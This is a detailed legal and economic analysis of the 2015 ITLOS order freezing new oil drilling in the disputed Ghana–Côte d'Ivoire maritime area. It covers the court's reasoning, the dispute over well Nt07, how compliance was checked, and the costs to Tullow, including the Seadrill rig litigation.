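Article 290 allows measures to preserve the "respective rights" of the parties, and Ghana argued from the plural that its own rights had to be protected too. Its lawyers quoted earlier opinions by judges now hearing the case. Judge Wolfrum had written in 2001, in Ireland's case against the United Kingdom over the MOX nuclear plant, that a court ordering interim measures has to consider the rights of all parties. Judge Abraham had written in 2006, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their border river, that a court faces conflicting claims and "cannot avoid weighing those rights against each other". On the second day, Sands, for Ghana, said that Pellet, for Côte d'Ivoire, had finally conceded that the measures must also preserve Ghana's rights.

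Mensah gives the fullest account of this balancing. He starts from a 1996 order in a case between Cameroon and Nigeria, in which the International Court of Justice held that interim measures should preserve whatever rights the court may later find belong to either side. Before judgment those possible rights usually conflict, so the judges have to weigh them, a point Mensah makes in words very close to Abraham's. On Ghana's side, he counts that a suspension would cripple the industry, disrupt contracts and endanger the sea. He also notes that Ghana had given an undertaking about its records and might have to pay reparations if it lost. He concludes that the ban on new drilling "takes due account of the interests and rights of both parties".

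Mensah then goes further than his colleagues. In his view, the order recognises that Ghana's activities were reasonable and takes into account Ghana's contention that they were legitimate and that Côte d'Ivoire had long acquiesced in them. That reading is hard to reconcile with the judges' refusal to compare the two claims. A court can decline to stop a project because stopping it would cost too much, without approving of how it began. Mensah was probably describing his own reasons for agreeing.

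The judges in effect had three options, and either state might win the case. The table below shows the losses under each combination of option and winner. A loss counts as recoverable if the state that caused it would have to pay for it after judgment. In April 2015 the judges assumed that Ghana would have to pay for the losses it caused.

| | If Ghana wins the area | If Côte d'Ivoire wins all or part of it |
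|---|---|---|
| **No order** | No loss to either state | Oil revenue: recoverable. New holes in the seabed: not recoverable. Exclusive knowledge of the resources: not recoverable |
| **Freeze** | Delay to wells not yet drilled: not recoverable | Revenue from existing wells: recoverable. Further change to the seabed and reservoirs from those wells: not recoverable. Exclusive knowledge: not recoverable, though measure (b) restricts its use |
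| **Full suspension** | Extra costs, late revenue and lost contractors: not recoverable. Any damage to the sea from neglected equipment: not recoverable | A later start to production, if Côte d'Ivoire wanted the oil soon: not recoverable. Any damage to the sea from neglected equipment: not recoverable |

Ghana's losses from a suspension would have been mostly financial, and the judges had treated money as replaceable when Côte d'Ivoire was losing it, which looks like a double standard. Ghana's lawyers invited this objection by calling the harm unquantifiable while presenting Tullow's estimate of it in dollars.

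There is a good reason to treat the two states' losses differently, although the judges did not give it. They assumed that Ghana would owe compensation if it pumped Ivorian oil. But if Côte d'Ivoire obtained a suspension and then lost the case, nothing in Article 290 would oblige it to compensate Ghana, Tullow or the contractors for the years operations were suspended. English courts usually address this problem by requiring a party that seeks an interim injunction to promise to cover the other side's losses if the claim fails. Without such a promise, Ghana could have calculated its loss exactly and still had no one to recover it from. This is the best defence of the "undue burden" finding, at least for the part of the loss that would have fallen on Ghana and its companies.

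The table also helps explain why the judges chose the middle row. With no order, Côte d'Ivoire might win the area and find more wells in it, while with a full suspension, Ghana might win and find its largest investment half built and its contractors gone. The freeze avoided the worst of both outcomes, and it makes most sense for a court that won't guess who will win. Someone who shared Mensah's low opinion of the Ivorian case might reasonably have preferred no order, because they would have thought the losses in the right-hand column unlikely. Abraham's 2006 opinion left room for that approach, since he thought a court should give "some thought to the merits" before it grants interim measures.

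Sands also defended a narrow remedy by arguing that if a merely plausible claim were enough to close a neighbour's oil industry, Ghana could claim an area on the Ivorian side of the line and return to Hamburg for the same order against Côte d'Ivoire. He was exaggerating, since Ghana would also have had to show urgency and irreparable prejudice. But Ivorian drilling changes rock as permanently as Ghanaian drilling does, so on the judges' reasoning those tests would not have been much of an obstacle. It is more important that an order not be ruinous when it is this easy to obtain.

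How much the drilling ban harmed Ghana depended on how many wells it still needed. Tullow Oil told investors in *Ghana and Cote d'Ivoire maritime boundary arbitration update April 2015* (2015) that the TEN project was over 55 per cent complete and that it had already drilled all ten wells it expected to use at the start of production. It still expected the first oil in mid-2016. Marine Technology News reported the decision as good news for Ghana and Tullow, partly because those wells had been drilled. It added that Ghana needed the revenue while it tried to stabilise its economy with help from the International Monetary Fund.

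The order was much harder on companies that had found oil but had not yet drilled enough wells to produce it. Eight of Ghana's nine affected concessions were still being explored and assessed. Bankes is thinking of such companies when he questions whether the judges struck a fair balance. A company that had spent heavily on a discovery would have to leave it undeveloped for at least two years, and would press Ghana to find a way round the ban, which Ghana could do only with Côte d'Ivoire's agreement. Bankes thinks the order therefore probably gave Côte d'Ivoire much more bargaining power, even though it had not proved that it owned any of the seabed.

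He is probably right about the bargaining power, but that does not make the balance unfair. Before the order, Ghana could drill wherever it liked in the triangle while the two governments argued, and every new well strengthened its position. The freeze removed some of that advantage and left Ghana with TEN, by far the most valuable project in the area.

### Irreversible change from existing wells

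The refusal to suspend ongoing operations is in tension with the judges' view of harm. Their finding of permanent change in paragraph 88 covered Ghana's ongoing exploration and exploitation as well as future wells. Yet they let crews complete the existing wells and drain the reservoirs through them, which is also irreversible.

Letting existing operations continue could be defended on the ground that they would alter the subsoil little further, because the wells had already been drilled. This argument works for completing a well, which adds little to the damage done by drilling. It is weaker for production, because draining a reservoir over several years may well alter the subsoil more than drilling one extra well would, and the judges did not compare the two.

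A better defence is that irreparable prejudice is a condition an applicant must meet before a court will step in, and meeting it doesn't entitle the applicant to everything it wants. Since Article 290 leaves the choice of measures to the court, the judges could consistently find that all of Ghana's work threatened permanent change and still stop only the part that could be stopped at a tolerable cost. On this view, both new drilling and production from old wells do irreversible harm, and the judges banned the drilling because giving it up would cost Ghana less.

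That makes the order coherent, but irreversibility alone cannot explain why the judges banned new drilling and let existing operations continue. They also needed the financial evidence to justify that distinction. If TEN had been a single exploration well with no equipment on the seabed, the same finding of harm could have supported a halt to everything except seismic surveys.

### Unequal proof of danger to the sea

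The judges demanded much more evidence that Ghana's operations endangered the environment than that stopping them would be dangerous. Côte d'Ivoire submitted satellite images that it said showed "endemic pollution" at Jubilee, and pointed to dead whales on Ghana's beaches. At the hearing, Brillembourg, for Ghana, showed the judges that one patch of supposed pollution looked identical to the shadow of a cloud beside it. She also said that an oil slick reported near Jubilee by an airline passenger had turned out on inspection to be seaweed. Whales had also washed up in Togo, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, and investigators had found no correlation with Ghana's oil work. The judges held that Côte d'Ivoire had not shown an imminent risk of serious harm.

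Alison Macdonald, for Ghana, had told the judges that claims of environmental harm need "sound and persuasive expert evidence", and that the environment is "not a trump card". Ghana's warning about the danger of stopping would probably have fallen short of that standard. In their speeches of 29 March, its lawyers described the financial damage at length and did not mention flooded wells. When Sands said the next day that equipment would degrade, he was talking about damage to the investment. The judges nevertheless accepted that a full suspension "could also cause harm to the marine environment", and they singled out deteriorating equipment as the cause.

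The danger was plausible, because steel corrodes in seawater and a well that nobody maintains may eventually leak. But Ghana's own schedule suggests that wells could safely sit idle for some time. Tullow had drilled all ten of its starting wells more than a year before it planned to produce from them, so some were going to wait for months whatever the judges decided. The danger would come from leaving wells and equipment without proper care for much longer than that.

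The judges could have ordered a suspension with an exception for maintenance and safety work, which would have stopped the oil project while letting crews inspect the wells, protect the equipment and respond to leaks. They don't discuss this option in paragraphs 97 to 102. The exception would have removed much of the environmental objection to a suspension but very little of the financial one, because Ghana would have been paying for upkeep with no oil to sell.

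It is still defensible that the judges required less proof from Ghana. Côte d'Ivoire had to prove the danger it alleged because it wanted the court to use an exceptional power, while Ghana was resisting that power and only had to give the judges a reason for caution. The judges would also have been responsible for the results of their own order, and an order made partly to protect the sea should not create a new danger to it. The refusal did not depend on this danger, because the judges had already found the burden on Ghana undue before they added, in paragraph 101, that a suspension could also harm the marine environment.

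## What counted as new drilling, and how compliance was checked

The judges banned "new drilling" without defining either word. For most work the meaning was clear enough. Ghana could not let a company start a well in untouched seabed, but it could let crews fit pipes and valves in a well that had already reached its full depth. It was less clear whether the ban covered deepening a well that a rig had started before 25 April 2015 and left unfinished. Tullow had such a well at TEN, Nt07, and Ghana let the company drill it deeper that summer.

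### Two readings of the ban

In its last written pleading, Côte d'Ivoire (2016) argued that the order banned any crushing of rock that was not under way on 25 April 2015. That would cover every new well and the deepening of any unfinished well that no rig was drilling on that date. Côte d'Ivoire pointed out that the judges could have written "no new wells" but had chosen a broader phrase. At the hearing in March 2015, its lawyer Michel Pitron had described drilling as the crushing of rock by a rotating bit, and Ghana had not objected.

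Côte d'Ivoire also quoted dictionaries and oil industry glossaries, but they supported its case less than it thought. A glossary from Colorado's oil and gas regulator counts deepening a well as drilling, but it also counts completing, testing and plugging one. Côte d'Ivoire accepted that Ghana could keep using holes it had already drilled. The French oil company Total notes in its glossary that *forage*, the French word for drilling, can also mean the resulting hole or a finished well. In that sense a new *forage* is a new well, as Ghana argued.

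Côte d'Ivoire had a better argument from the purpose of the order. The judges had acted because no payment could restore the seabed and subsoil. On this view, they let Ghana use what it had drilled by 25 April 2015 but did not let it do further damage, and deepening an existing hole would destroy more rock.

Ghana replied that its operators had only worked on wells they had already drilled, to prepare them for production. It relied on paragraphs 99 and 100 of the order, where the judges declined to suspend ongoing activities "in respect of which drilling has already taken place". An unfinished well fits those words, since some drilling has taken place there. According to ITLOS's 2017 judgment, Ghana added that it had planned and approved all the TEN wells long before the case began. That did not help it much, because on Ghana's own reading Tullow could not start a well after the order, even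 one Ghana had already approved.

*…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015), a Business Analyst press report published four days after the order, quotes Mensah describing the measure as a ban on "new exploration or exploitation drilling". His wording suggests that the ban applied to new drilling whatever the well's purpose, but it does not settle whether deepening an old well counted as new drilling.

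The two readings differ on only one kind of work.

| Work after 25 April 2015 | Côte d'Ivoire's reading | Ghana's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a well already at full depth | Allowed | Allowed |
| Finishing a hole that a rig was drilling on that date | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deepening an unfinished well that no rig was drilling on that date | Banned | Allowed |
| Starting a new well | Banned | Banned |

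Both readings have awkward results. Under Côte d'Ivoire's, whether a company may finish a well depends on what the rig was doing on the day of the order. If Tullow had still been drilling Nt07 that day, it could have continued to the bottom and destroyed the same rock. Ghana's reading would let a company that expected a ban start several shallow holes beforehand and deepen them afterwards. The eight weeks between Côte d'Ivoire's request and the order were long enough to do this.

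### Well Nt07

Tullow intended the Nt07 well as a water injector. By Côte d'Ivoire's account, which draws on the operator's drilling reports, the rig *Stena DrillMAX* first cut into the seabed there on 15 March 2015, sixteen days after Côte d'Ivoire had asked for a full suspension and two weeks before the hearing. Drilling stopped at some point before the order, then resumed on 13 July at 2,740 metres and ended on 5 August at 4,136 metres. These 24 days added 1,396 metres, about a third of the final depth. Drillers usually measure depth from the rig, so these depths may include the water above the well, in which case the second phase cut more than a third of the rock.

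Côte d'Ivoire accused Ghana of hiding the well, Nt07, from the judges. On 18 March, three days after drilling began, Tullow's Paul McDade signed a witness statement that mentioned ten wells at TEN and three exploration wells nearby. He left out Nt07, but he was describing the appraisal programme, and Nt07 was a water injector, which did not belong in that list. Ghana's agent's statement at the hearing on 30 March that the wells in the area "were drilled many years ago" is harder to excuse, because according to Côte d'Ivoire the rig was drilling Nt07 at the time. Ghana acknowledged an eleventh well in July 2016, after Côte d'Ivoire had asked about it, and said that Tullow had drilled it "to a very substantial depth" before the order.

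If Côte d'Ivoire is right about this, the judges wrote paragraphs 99 and 100 without knowing that the area contained a half-drilled well. They were probably not considering such a well, so the wording alone is weak evidence of what they would have wanted for Nt07.

The judges spared ongoing activities because stopping them might cause financial loss and environmental danger. That reason applies only weakly to Nt07. McDade later listed it among the wells that Tullow would bring into use after TEN had started production, and Côte d'Ivoire concluded that finishing it was not necessary to prevent the financial loss that concerned the judges. Ghana answered that water injectors ensure adequate production and proper maintenance of the reservoir. Both statements can be true, since TEN could start without Nt07 but produce less oil later. That loss would still have been far smaller than the cost of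 halting the whole project. Leaving the well unfinished for a while also seems not to have been dangerous, because Tullow itself had done so for at least eleven weeks.

Ghana says nobody sped up the drilling to get ahead of the court's order, and Côte d'Ivoire has no direct proof that anyone did. But if Tullow had started Nt07 six weeks later, both governments would have agreed that the order prohibited it.

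On 11 June 2015, about a month before drilling resumed, Marietta Brew Appiah-Oppong, Ghana's agent in the case, wrote to Tullow's managing director. Côte d'Ivoire treats the letter as express permission to continue, and guesses that Tullow had asked whether the work was lawful. If it had, Ghana answered the question itself, and ITLOS's chronology of the case lists no request from either government for the judges to explain what "new drilling" meant.

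### The finding of no new drilling

Nt07 was one part of a larger complaint. Côte d'Ivoire counted 15 campaigns of activity by two rigs at TEN between 25 April 2015 and 30 September 2016. The rigs worked for 496 days. The operator had filed drilling reports for 107 of those days, spread over eight of the eleven wells, and completion reports for the rest.

The second phase at Nt07 accounts for 24 of the 107 days, which leaves 83 for the other seven wells. McDade had explained that Tullow usually drilled a TEN well in one or two operations, sealed it temporarily, and then brought a rig back to deepen it, complete it or do both. Some of the 83 days may therefore have involved cutting new rock, but a drilling report alone does not show how much, and Côte d'Ivoire's pleading gives depths only for Nt07. Its claim that no rig was drilling at TEN when the judges issued the order is better supported.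 The only operation in progress was the completion of a well called Nt02-GI by the second rig, *West Leo*, so on Côte d'Ivoire's reading any later cutting of rock was a breach.

The judges ruled on the complaint in September 2017. Bankes, in *ITLOS Judgment in the Maritime Boundary Dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire*, notes that they relied on the Tribunal's "inherent competence" to do so and did not need special consent from the two states. Côte d'Ivoire wanted only a declaration that Ghana had broken the order, so no fine or payment depended on the ruling.

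In paragraphs 650 to 652, the judges accepted that Ghana or companies under its control had drilled in the disputed area after the order. But because this drilling took place "on wells already drilled", they held that it was part of the ongoing activities they had allowed in paragraphs 99 and 100 of the order, and that Ghana had done no "new drilling". The ruling was unanimous, so the judge chosen by Côte d'Ivoire joined it.

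The reasoning is thin. The judges described the wells as already drilled, but the parties disputed whether that was true of Nt07, which still had a third of its depth to go. In those three paragraphs, the judges did not name the well, respond to the definition of drilling as the crushing of rock, or return to their own finding that permanent change to the seabed was the harm to prevent. Earlier in the judgment, they wrote that Ghana had "finally suspended its activities" to comply with the order, which is a poor description of a period in which two rigs worked for 496 days.

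The result can still be defended. The judges deliberately let ongoing activities continue, and they wrote paragraph 99 broadly enough to include a partly drilled well. Extending an existing hole is also a smaller intrusion than opening one somewhere else. Ghana's reading fits the order well for the ten wells that Tullow needed at the start of production, but for Nt07 it fits the order's wording better than the judges' stated reasons for it.

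The ruling means that the freeze applied to wells, so a company could go on drilling any well it had started before 25 April 2015. The judges set no minimum depth, so it is unclear whether a hole of a few metres would have counted as a started well. They also had no occasion to consider a sidetrack, a new branch drilled from the side of an existing well to reach different rock. A sidetrack can involve nearly as much new drilling as a separate well, and the judgment supports arguments on both sides about whether the freeze would have covered one.

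### Seventeen months of reports and letters

The order required each state to report on its compliance by 25 May 2015, according to the tribunal's press release (ITLOS, 2015). The judges set no later reporting dates, but after that the Special Chamber's president, Boualem Bouguetaia, could ask for any further information he thought appropriate.

On 4 May Ghana wrote to the oil companies under its authority, asking them to "keep adequate records" of what they did to comply. Both governments filed their reports on 25 May, and the court's registrar sent each side the other's report the next day. Côte d'Ivoire then learned from public sources that rigs were drilling in the area, and asked Ghana for details.

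The table lists the main steps alongside the work in progress at the time, using dates Côte d'Ivoire took from the rig reports.

| Date | Step | Rig campaign in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Both states file initial reports | Well En01 |
| 27 July 2015 | Côte d'Ivoire's agent writes to ask what work is under way | Well Nt07 |
| 10 September 2015 | The two sides meet in Accra | Well En06 |
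| 4 July 2016 | Côte d'Ivoire asks again in writing | Well Nt01 |
| 29 August 2016 | Côte d'Ivoire asks Bouguetaia to order disclosure | Well En06 |
| 23 September 2016 | Bouguetaia tells Ghana to send documents | None on the wells with drilling reports |
| 14 October 2016 | Ghana sends documents | None known |

Côte d'Ivoire sent its first letter during the drilling of the last section of Nt07. The two sides, including specialists from both countries, met five weeks after the drilling finished. Ghana says it answered all the letter's questions at that meeting and in the work that followed. Côte d'Ivoire says it had to repeat its request at the meeting and that Ghana kept refusing to hand over documents.

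By August 2016 Côte d'Ivoire wanted the daily reports on the work of the two rigs and a file that it believed Ghana had told the oil companies to compile on their compliance. According to ITLOS's account of the procedure, Ghana replied on 16 September that the order did not require it to produce every document about activities in the area, and that the papers were not "reasonably necessary" to understand what it was doing. Bouguetaia consulted the other judges and a week later asked Ghana to provide the file and all reports on the two rigs by 14 October. Ghana replied on the last day, and the registrar passed the documents to Côte d'Ivoire on 17 October, four weeks before its final pleading was due.

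The judges wrote that Ghana had sent the documents Bouguetaia asked for, but Côte d'Ivoire complained that the companies' file was missing and that Ghana claimed it could not specifically ask companies to submit one. There may never have been such a file, since Ghana's May 2015 letter had asked the companies only to keep records. But it is hard to understand why a government that licenses oil companies could not ask to see those records.

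### Why late disclosure was not a breach

Côte d'Ivoire argued that Ghana's refusals violated measure (1)(e), which required both states to pursue cooperation. The judges agreed that Ghana had not provided everything Côte d'Ivoire requested until Bouguetaia stepped in, but held that this conduct "cannot reasonably be considered to constitute a violation". They cited the Accra meeting and the documents of October 2016 as evidence that Ghana had cooperated, and gave no fuller explanation.

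This was probably because the order required very little disclosure. The judges told the two states to cooperate, but set no deadline for answering each other's questions and gave neither state a right to the other's documents. Ghana had only two deadlines, for its initial report and its reply to Bouguetaia, and it met both. The judges could have ordered prompt disclosure to the other side if they had wanted it.

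A general duty to cooperate does not require a state to hand over daily rig reports on request. Côte d'Ivoire could reply that Article 290 requires prompt compliance, and that Ghana needed only three weeks to find the papers once Bouguetaia asked. Those are fair reasons to think that Ghana cooperated grudgingly, but they do not extend the duty to cover such requests.

The delay still mattered, because the reports showing how far Tullow had deepened Nt07 reached Côte d'Ivoire fourteen months after the drilling ended. If the judges had then decided that the work was new drilling, they could have declared a breach, but they could not have undone the drilling. When a measure is meant to prevent permanent physical change, checks this late can establish responsibility but cannot prevent the harm.

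### What the judges could verify

The Special Chamber had no inspector and relied on what the two governments sent it. It introduced its finding on drilling with the words "according to the information communicated to it". Neither ITLOS's chronology nor the procedural history in the judgment mentions a site visit or a court-appointed expert, although Article 289 of the Convention allows a court to choose scientific or technical experts to sit with it without a vote.

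Drilling rigs are easy to see from a distance, and Côte d'Ivoire knew which two were working at TEN. But a rig stands over a well both to deepen it and to complete it, and an observer on a passing ship could not tell which job the crew was doing. The daily reports kept by the operator, Tullow, could show this because they recorded the depth of the hole. On Côte d'Ivoire's reading of the ban, then, nobody could check compliance without Tullow's own paperwork.

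A rule about wells is easier to check, which is a practical argument for the judges' reading. An outsider with a list of the existing wells could check each rig's position against it. The judges do not seem to have had a reliable list, since by Côte d'Ivoire's account Ghana did not acknowledge the eleventh well until July 2016. They could have required Ghana to give the position and depth of every well in its initial report. That would have revealed Nt07 seven weeks before drilling resumed, in time for Côte d'Ivoire to ask for a ruling.

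Relying on the parties' own documents worked surprisingly well. The rig reports that Ghana handed over gave Côte d'Ivoire its best evidence, and McDade confirmed in a statement for Ghana that drilling at Nt07 had continued after the order. By the hearing in February 2017, the dispute over Nt07 was mainly about what "new drilling" meant. But Bouguetaia had asked only for reports on the two rigs that Côte d'Ivoire had named, so his request would not have covered a third rig working unnoticed.

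The other measures received much less scrutiny. Côte d'Ivoire at first alleged that Ghana had broken its duty under measure (1)(c) to monitor its own activities, but dropped the argument in its final pleading and at the hearing. Ghana described steps it had taken to stop ships from colliding with the equipment or coming too close to it. The judges took note of these steps, but they are little evidence of whether anyone was watching for leaks. The judges therefore found that Ghana had complied with the order without any real test of its environmental monitoring.

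Côte d'Ivoire did not allege a breach of measure (1)(b), which barred the use of exploration data to its detriment. It would have had trouble detecting one, because rig reports record what a drill did, not who later studied the results. Its main protection was Ghana's recorded undertaking to keep the data and hand it over if the judges ordered it to.

By July 2016 Ghana was less willing to share that data. It told the judges that the information was commercially confidential and had cost a great deal to gather, and that they would need to ensure Côte d'Ivoire was not "unjustly enriched" by receiving it without paying. Côte d'Ivoire answered that a state cannot charge for information it obtained by violating its neighbour's rights. Ghana's position is hard to reconcile with its 2015 undertaking. The judges never had to decide whether Ghana could demand payment, because the boundary they drew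 left all of Ghana's oil activities on Ghana's side.

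## What the freeze cost the oil project and who paid

The freeze lasted 882 days, from 25 April 2015 until the judgment of 23 September 2017. For the first seventeen months it barely affected the TEN project, because Tullow had already drilled the ten wells it needed to start production and the order let it complete them. The costs came after that work ran out. By then the oil price had fallen and a production ship at another field had broken down, so losses caused by the order have to be carefully separated from losses with other causes.

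The oil companies reacted calmly to the order. Energy Voice quoted Tullow's spokesman, George Cazenove, as saying that TEN "can move ahead". The news agency GNA reported that Kosmos Energy, one of Tullow's partners at TEN, fully expected the work to continue as planned. Both companies had a motive to reassure shareholders. Barclays valued Tullow's assets at 527 pence a share, and its stake in TEN at 157 pence.

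Tullow's managers wrote much the same in private. On the day of the order, David Lawrie, Tullow's vice-president for West Africa, described the position as "business as usual" in an email quoted in *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (Teare, 2018). Teare, an English judge, was deciding a later dispute over one of the project's rigs, and his judgment draws heavily on Tullow's internal documents. It also confirms Côte d'Ivoire's guess that Tullow had asked Ghana whether it could keep drilling Nt07.

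The freeze did not delay the first oil from TEN, which came in August 2016, on time and on budget according to Tullow Oil's *2016 Full Year Results* (2017).

### Thirteen missing wells

After the judgment, Peace FM Online reported that the freeze had stopped Tullow from drilling 13 more wells, on top of the 11 it had drilled. Other records support these figures, which total 24. Lawrie told the English court that the order materially affected plans for as many as 24 wells at TEN, and Tullow Oil's *2017 Full Year Results* (2018) put the number drilled so far at 11.

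The order barred at most 13 wells. Two wells in the approved TEN plan (EN13 and TW01) already existed as uncompleted holes, and the order let Tullow complete them. If Lawrie's figure of 24 wells included both, the order barred only 11.

Few of the wells that went undrilled had been scheduled. Tullow's rig schedule from just before the order ran until 2018, and Teare found that only one TEN well was dropped from it. The rig *Stena DrillMAX* was due to drill that well, EN10, in June 2015, and the *West Leo* was due to complete it in September 2016 before leaving for the Greater Jubilee area, outside the disputed waters. Tullow had earlier planned to keep the *West Leo* at TEN until 2018, but its partners would not support two rigs, and Tullow had changed its plans before the judges ruled.

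On that schedule, most of the other wells would still have been undrilled in September 2017 even without the order. But the schedule could have changed, and Tullow might have found money for more wells once TEN was selling oil. The Business Analyst's report of April 2015 forecast that output would climb to nearly 80,000 barrels a day in 2017 with additional wells.

The ban also made some permitted work not worth doing, an effect that a count of banned wells would miss. Tullow could have completed EN13, a water injection well, for about US$60 million, but it was linked to another well, EN12, which Tullow could not drill. If Côte d'Ivoire won the area, EN12 might never be drilled and the money would be wasted. Teare accepted that it was reasonable not to complete EN13.

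### Oil that came up late

TEN pumps its oil to a converted ship that processes and stores it. The ship was designed to process up to 80,000 barrels a day, and the table compares the field's output with that capacity.

| Period | Average output (barrels a day) | Share of design capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, averaged over the whole year | 14,600 | 18% |
| 2017, as forecast in February 2017 | 50,000 | 63% |
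| 2017, actual | 56,000 | 70% |
| Last quarter of 2017 | About 67,000 | 84% |
| 2018, as forecast in February 2018 | 64,000 | 80% |

The 2016 figure understates the field's rate of production because it averages a few months of output over twelve. While the field was running that year, it produced roughly 40,000 barrels a day.

In February 2017 Tullow attributed its low forecast to trouble managing pressure in the Enyenra reservoir and to being unable to drill new wells until after the ruling. It did not say how much of the shortfall came from each. The two are connected, since an operator with a pressure problem might well want to drill another injection well.

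The missing wells seem to have been the smaller part of the problem. Output passed 70,000 barrels a day by the end of 2017 from the same 11 wells, and Tullow credited better management of production and water injection. Gary Thompson, who ran its West African business, was particularly pleased with this because the moratorium had delayed the development wells. More wells might have closed the remaining gap of about 10,000 barrels a day, and might have brought the improvement sooner.

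The freeze reduced output in 2017 by at most 24,000 barrels a day, the difference between actual output and the ship's full capacity. Over the year that comes to nearly 9 million barrels, worth about US$440 million at US$50 a barrel, which Ghana and the companies would have shared. The true loss must be a good deal lower, because this estimate assumes that extra wells would have kept the ship full from 1 January.

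Most of that oil was also only delayed. Tullow's reserve estimates for Ntomme and Enyenra did not change during the freeze, so the companies could still expect to produce it. They lost the use of the money in the meantime, which mattered to Tullow because it had US$4.8 billion of net debt at the end of 2016.

Apart from the freeze, the fall in the oil price also reduced revenue, and Ghana would have missed its forecast whatever the judges had decided. The finance ministry had forecast US$2.2 billion from TEN in 2017. Even if the production ship had run at full capacity all year and the state had kept all the revenue, reaching that figure would have required a price of about US$75 a barrel. Tullow's average selling price in 2016 was US$61.40.

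The interruption to drilling lasted longer than the freeze. After the judgment, Ghana told Tullow it could resume drilling, but the company had no rig on site. It hired the *Maersk Venturer* and planned to begin with a production well at Ntomme at the end of February 2018. On 26 February, five months after the ban ended, Kosmos Energy (2018) still described the restart as imminent. Kosmos expected the new wells to raise output towards 80,000 barrels a day.

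Some of that extra delay was probably unavoidable. Tullow did not know when the judges would rule or who would win, and a company in that position will hesitate to reserve an expensive rig. The order was also not the only reason for the absence of rigs. Tullow Oil (2019) linked its return to drilling in Ghana to both the end of the boundary case and Ghana's October 2017 approval of the company's plans for Greater Jubilee.

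### A rig with nothing to do

The largest bill that anyone tried to attribute to the freeze was for the drilling rig *West Leo*. Tullow had hired it from Seadrill until June 2018 at about US$600,000 a day. Oil prices then collapsed from 2014, reducing demand for rigs. By the end of 2016 a comparable rig cost between US$150,000 and US$200,000 a day, so Tullow was paying at least three times the market rate.

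The rig finished its work at TEN on 1 October 2016, when it completed Nt07. It should then have moved to Greater Jubilee, but Ghana had not given the approval Tullow needed for that project. Ghana had rejected the plan in December 2015, partly because of the proposed gas price. In February 2016 engineers found a damaged bearing on Jubilee's production ship. The damage sharply reduced how much oil the ship could process, and Tullow expected the repair to cost US$335 million. Teare found that this damage was probably why Ghana then did not answer Tullow's letters about the plan.

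The *West Leo* left Ghanaian waters in November and went to Las Palmas, where Seadrill laid it up. Tullow ended the contract in December 2016, a year and a half early.

Tullow could end the contract at any time, but it would then owe 60 per cent of the daily rate for every remaining day. The force majeure clause excused a party when a listed event outside its control prevented it from performing. One of the listed events was a "drilling moratorium imposed by the government". If such an event kept Tullow from performing for 60 days in a row, Tullow could end the contract without paying the fee.

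Tullow therefore had a strong incentive to blame the freeze for the idle rig. Some of its managers referred to "Project Voldemort", and one witness accepted that this was about ending the *West Leo* contract for force majeure. Mark MacFarlane, a Tullow director, asked in an email whether the company could use the order in this way "with a bit of manipulation". He told the court that he had chosen his words badly and had only wanted someone to check the contracts. Teare was not surprised that Tullow had looked for a way out, given the fall in rig rates, and went on to consider whether the clause applied.

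Tullow won the first point, which was whether Ghana had imposed a moratorium at all. Seadrill argued that it had not, because Ghana's letter of 4 May 2015 only invited Tullow to read the order and take appropriate steps. Teare disagreed, finding that Ghana plainly expected Tullow to obey the order and that Tullow knew this. The ban on new drilling was addressed to the Ghanaian state, but it therefore became a ban on the state's licensee too.

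The timing was less helpful to Tullow. It claimed that the moratorium began in October 2016, when the rig ran out of permitted work, but Teare held that it began in May 2015, as the loss of EN10 a month later showed. Tullow had therefore kept the *West Leo* busy under the moratorium for well over a year.

Tullow lost on causation. According to the official summary in Judiciary of England and Wales' *Seadrill Ghana Operations Limited v Tullow Ghana Limited* (2018), Teare read the clause as requiring the moratorium to be the sole effective cause of the rig's idleness. He found two effective causes. The moratorium kept Tullow from drilling new wells at TEN, and the lack of approval kept it out of Greater Jubilee. He called the second "a much greater impediment" because Tullow's plans for the rig had been nearly the same before and after the order. Ghana's failure to approve an oil project was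 not on the clause's list, so Tullow had to bear that risk.

Teare's second reason for ruling against Tullow was that it had not made reasonable efforts to work around the moratorium, as the contract required. Four existing wells needed work. Two at Jubilee had leaking pipes that Tullow had known about since around 2013. A third at Jubilee was waiting for completion, as was the gas well TW01 at TEN, inside the disputed area. Tullow had itself recommended completing those last two in 2016, but its partners refused. Teare held that Tullow could not turn down such work just because it was unprofitable, since Seadrill had an interest in the rig being used.

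Tullow's position on causation has some merit. When the Greater Jubilee plan stalled, the order ruled out the obvious alternative, which was to keep the *West Leo* at TEN and drill some of the missing wells. Comparing two rig schedules from 2015 does not account for the loss of that option.

Tullow probably would not have used it. The company spent 2016 looking for ways to cut spending. In July, Lawrie told the board that even without the broken bearing, Tullow should have been thinking about deferring the Greater Jubilee wells because of "low oil prices/high rig rates". The same objection applied to new wells drilled at TEN with that rig. When Tullow proposed completing TW01, MacFarlane reported that for Kosmos "the rig is the real issue". The price collapse probably explains the idle rig better than the freeze does.

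### How the companies divided the bill

Seadrill claimed US$277.4 million, and Teare awarded all of it except some value added tax. Tullow Oil's *High Court judgment Seadrill vs Tullow Ghana Ltd* gave a total of about US$254 million, while Oil & Gas 360's *Seadrill Partners awarded $273 million in High Court ruling* reported Seadrill's figure of US$273 million. Taxes may account for the difference. Tullow did not appeal, and Seadrill received about US$248 million, including interest but after tax and legal costs, according to World Oil's *Seadrill provides update on West Leo early termination litigation* (2018).

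This sum isn't part of the cost of the freeze, because Tullow had promised to hire the rig until 2018 long before the judges made their order and would have owed Seadrill money in any case. At most, the freeze took away Tullow's chance to get some wells in return.

Tullow expected its partners at TEN to share the payment. On the day of the judgment it estimated its own share at about US$140 million, of which it had already set aside US$128 million. But Kosmos had refused to contribute its fifth. In June 2016, before the *West Leo* fell idle, Kosmos had begun an arbitration over who should pay for the rig once it had finished the work the partners had approved for that year.

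The partners had approved the rig's work in annual budgets, but Kosmos Energy (2018) argued that their operating committee had never approved the five-year rig contract that Tullow signed. The arbitrators ruled for Kosmos on 17 July 2018, two weeks after Teare's judgment. Kosmos did not have to pay its US$50.8 million share of the Seadrill bill, and Tullow had to reimburse it about US$14 million plus interest. Tullow's estimate of US$140 million seems to have assumed that Kosmos would pay, so the award probably raised Tullow's part of the bill to about US$190 million.

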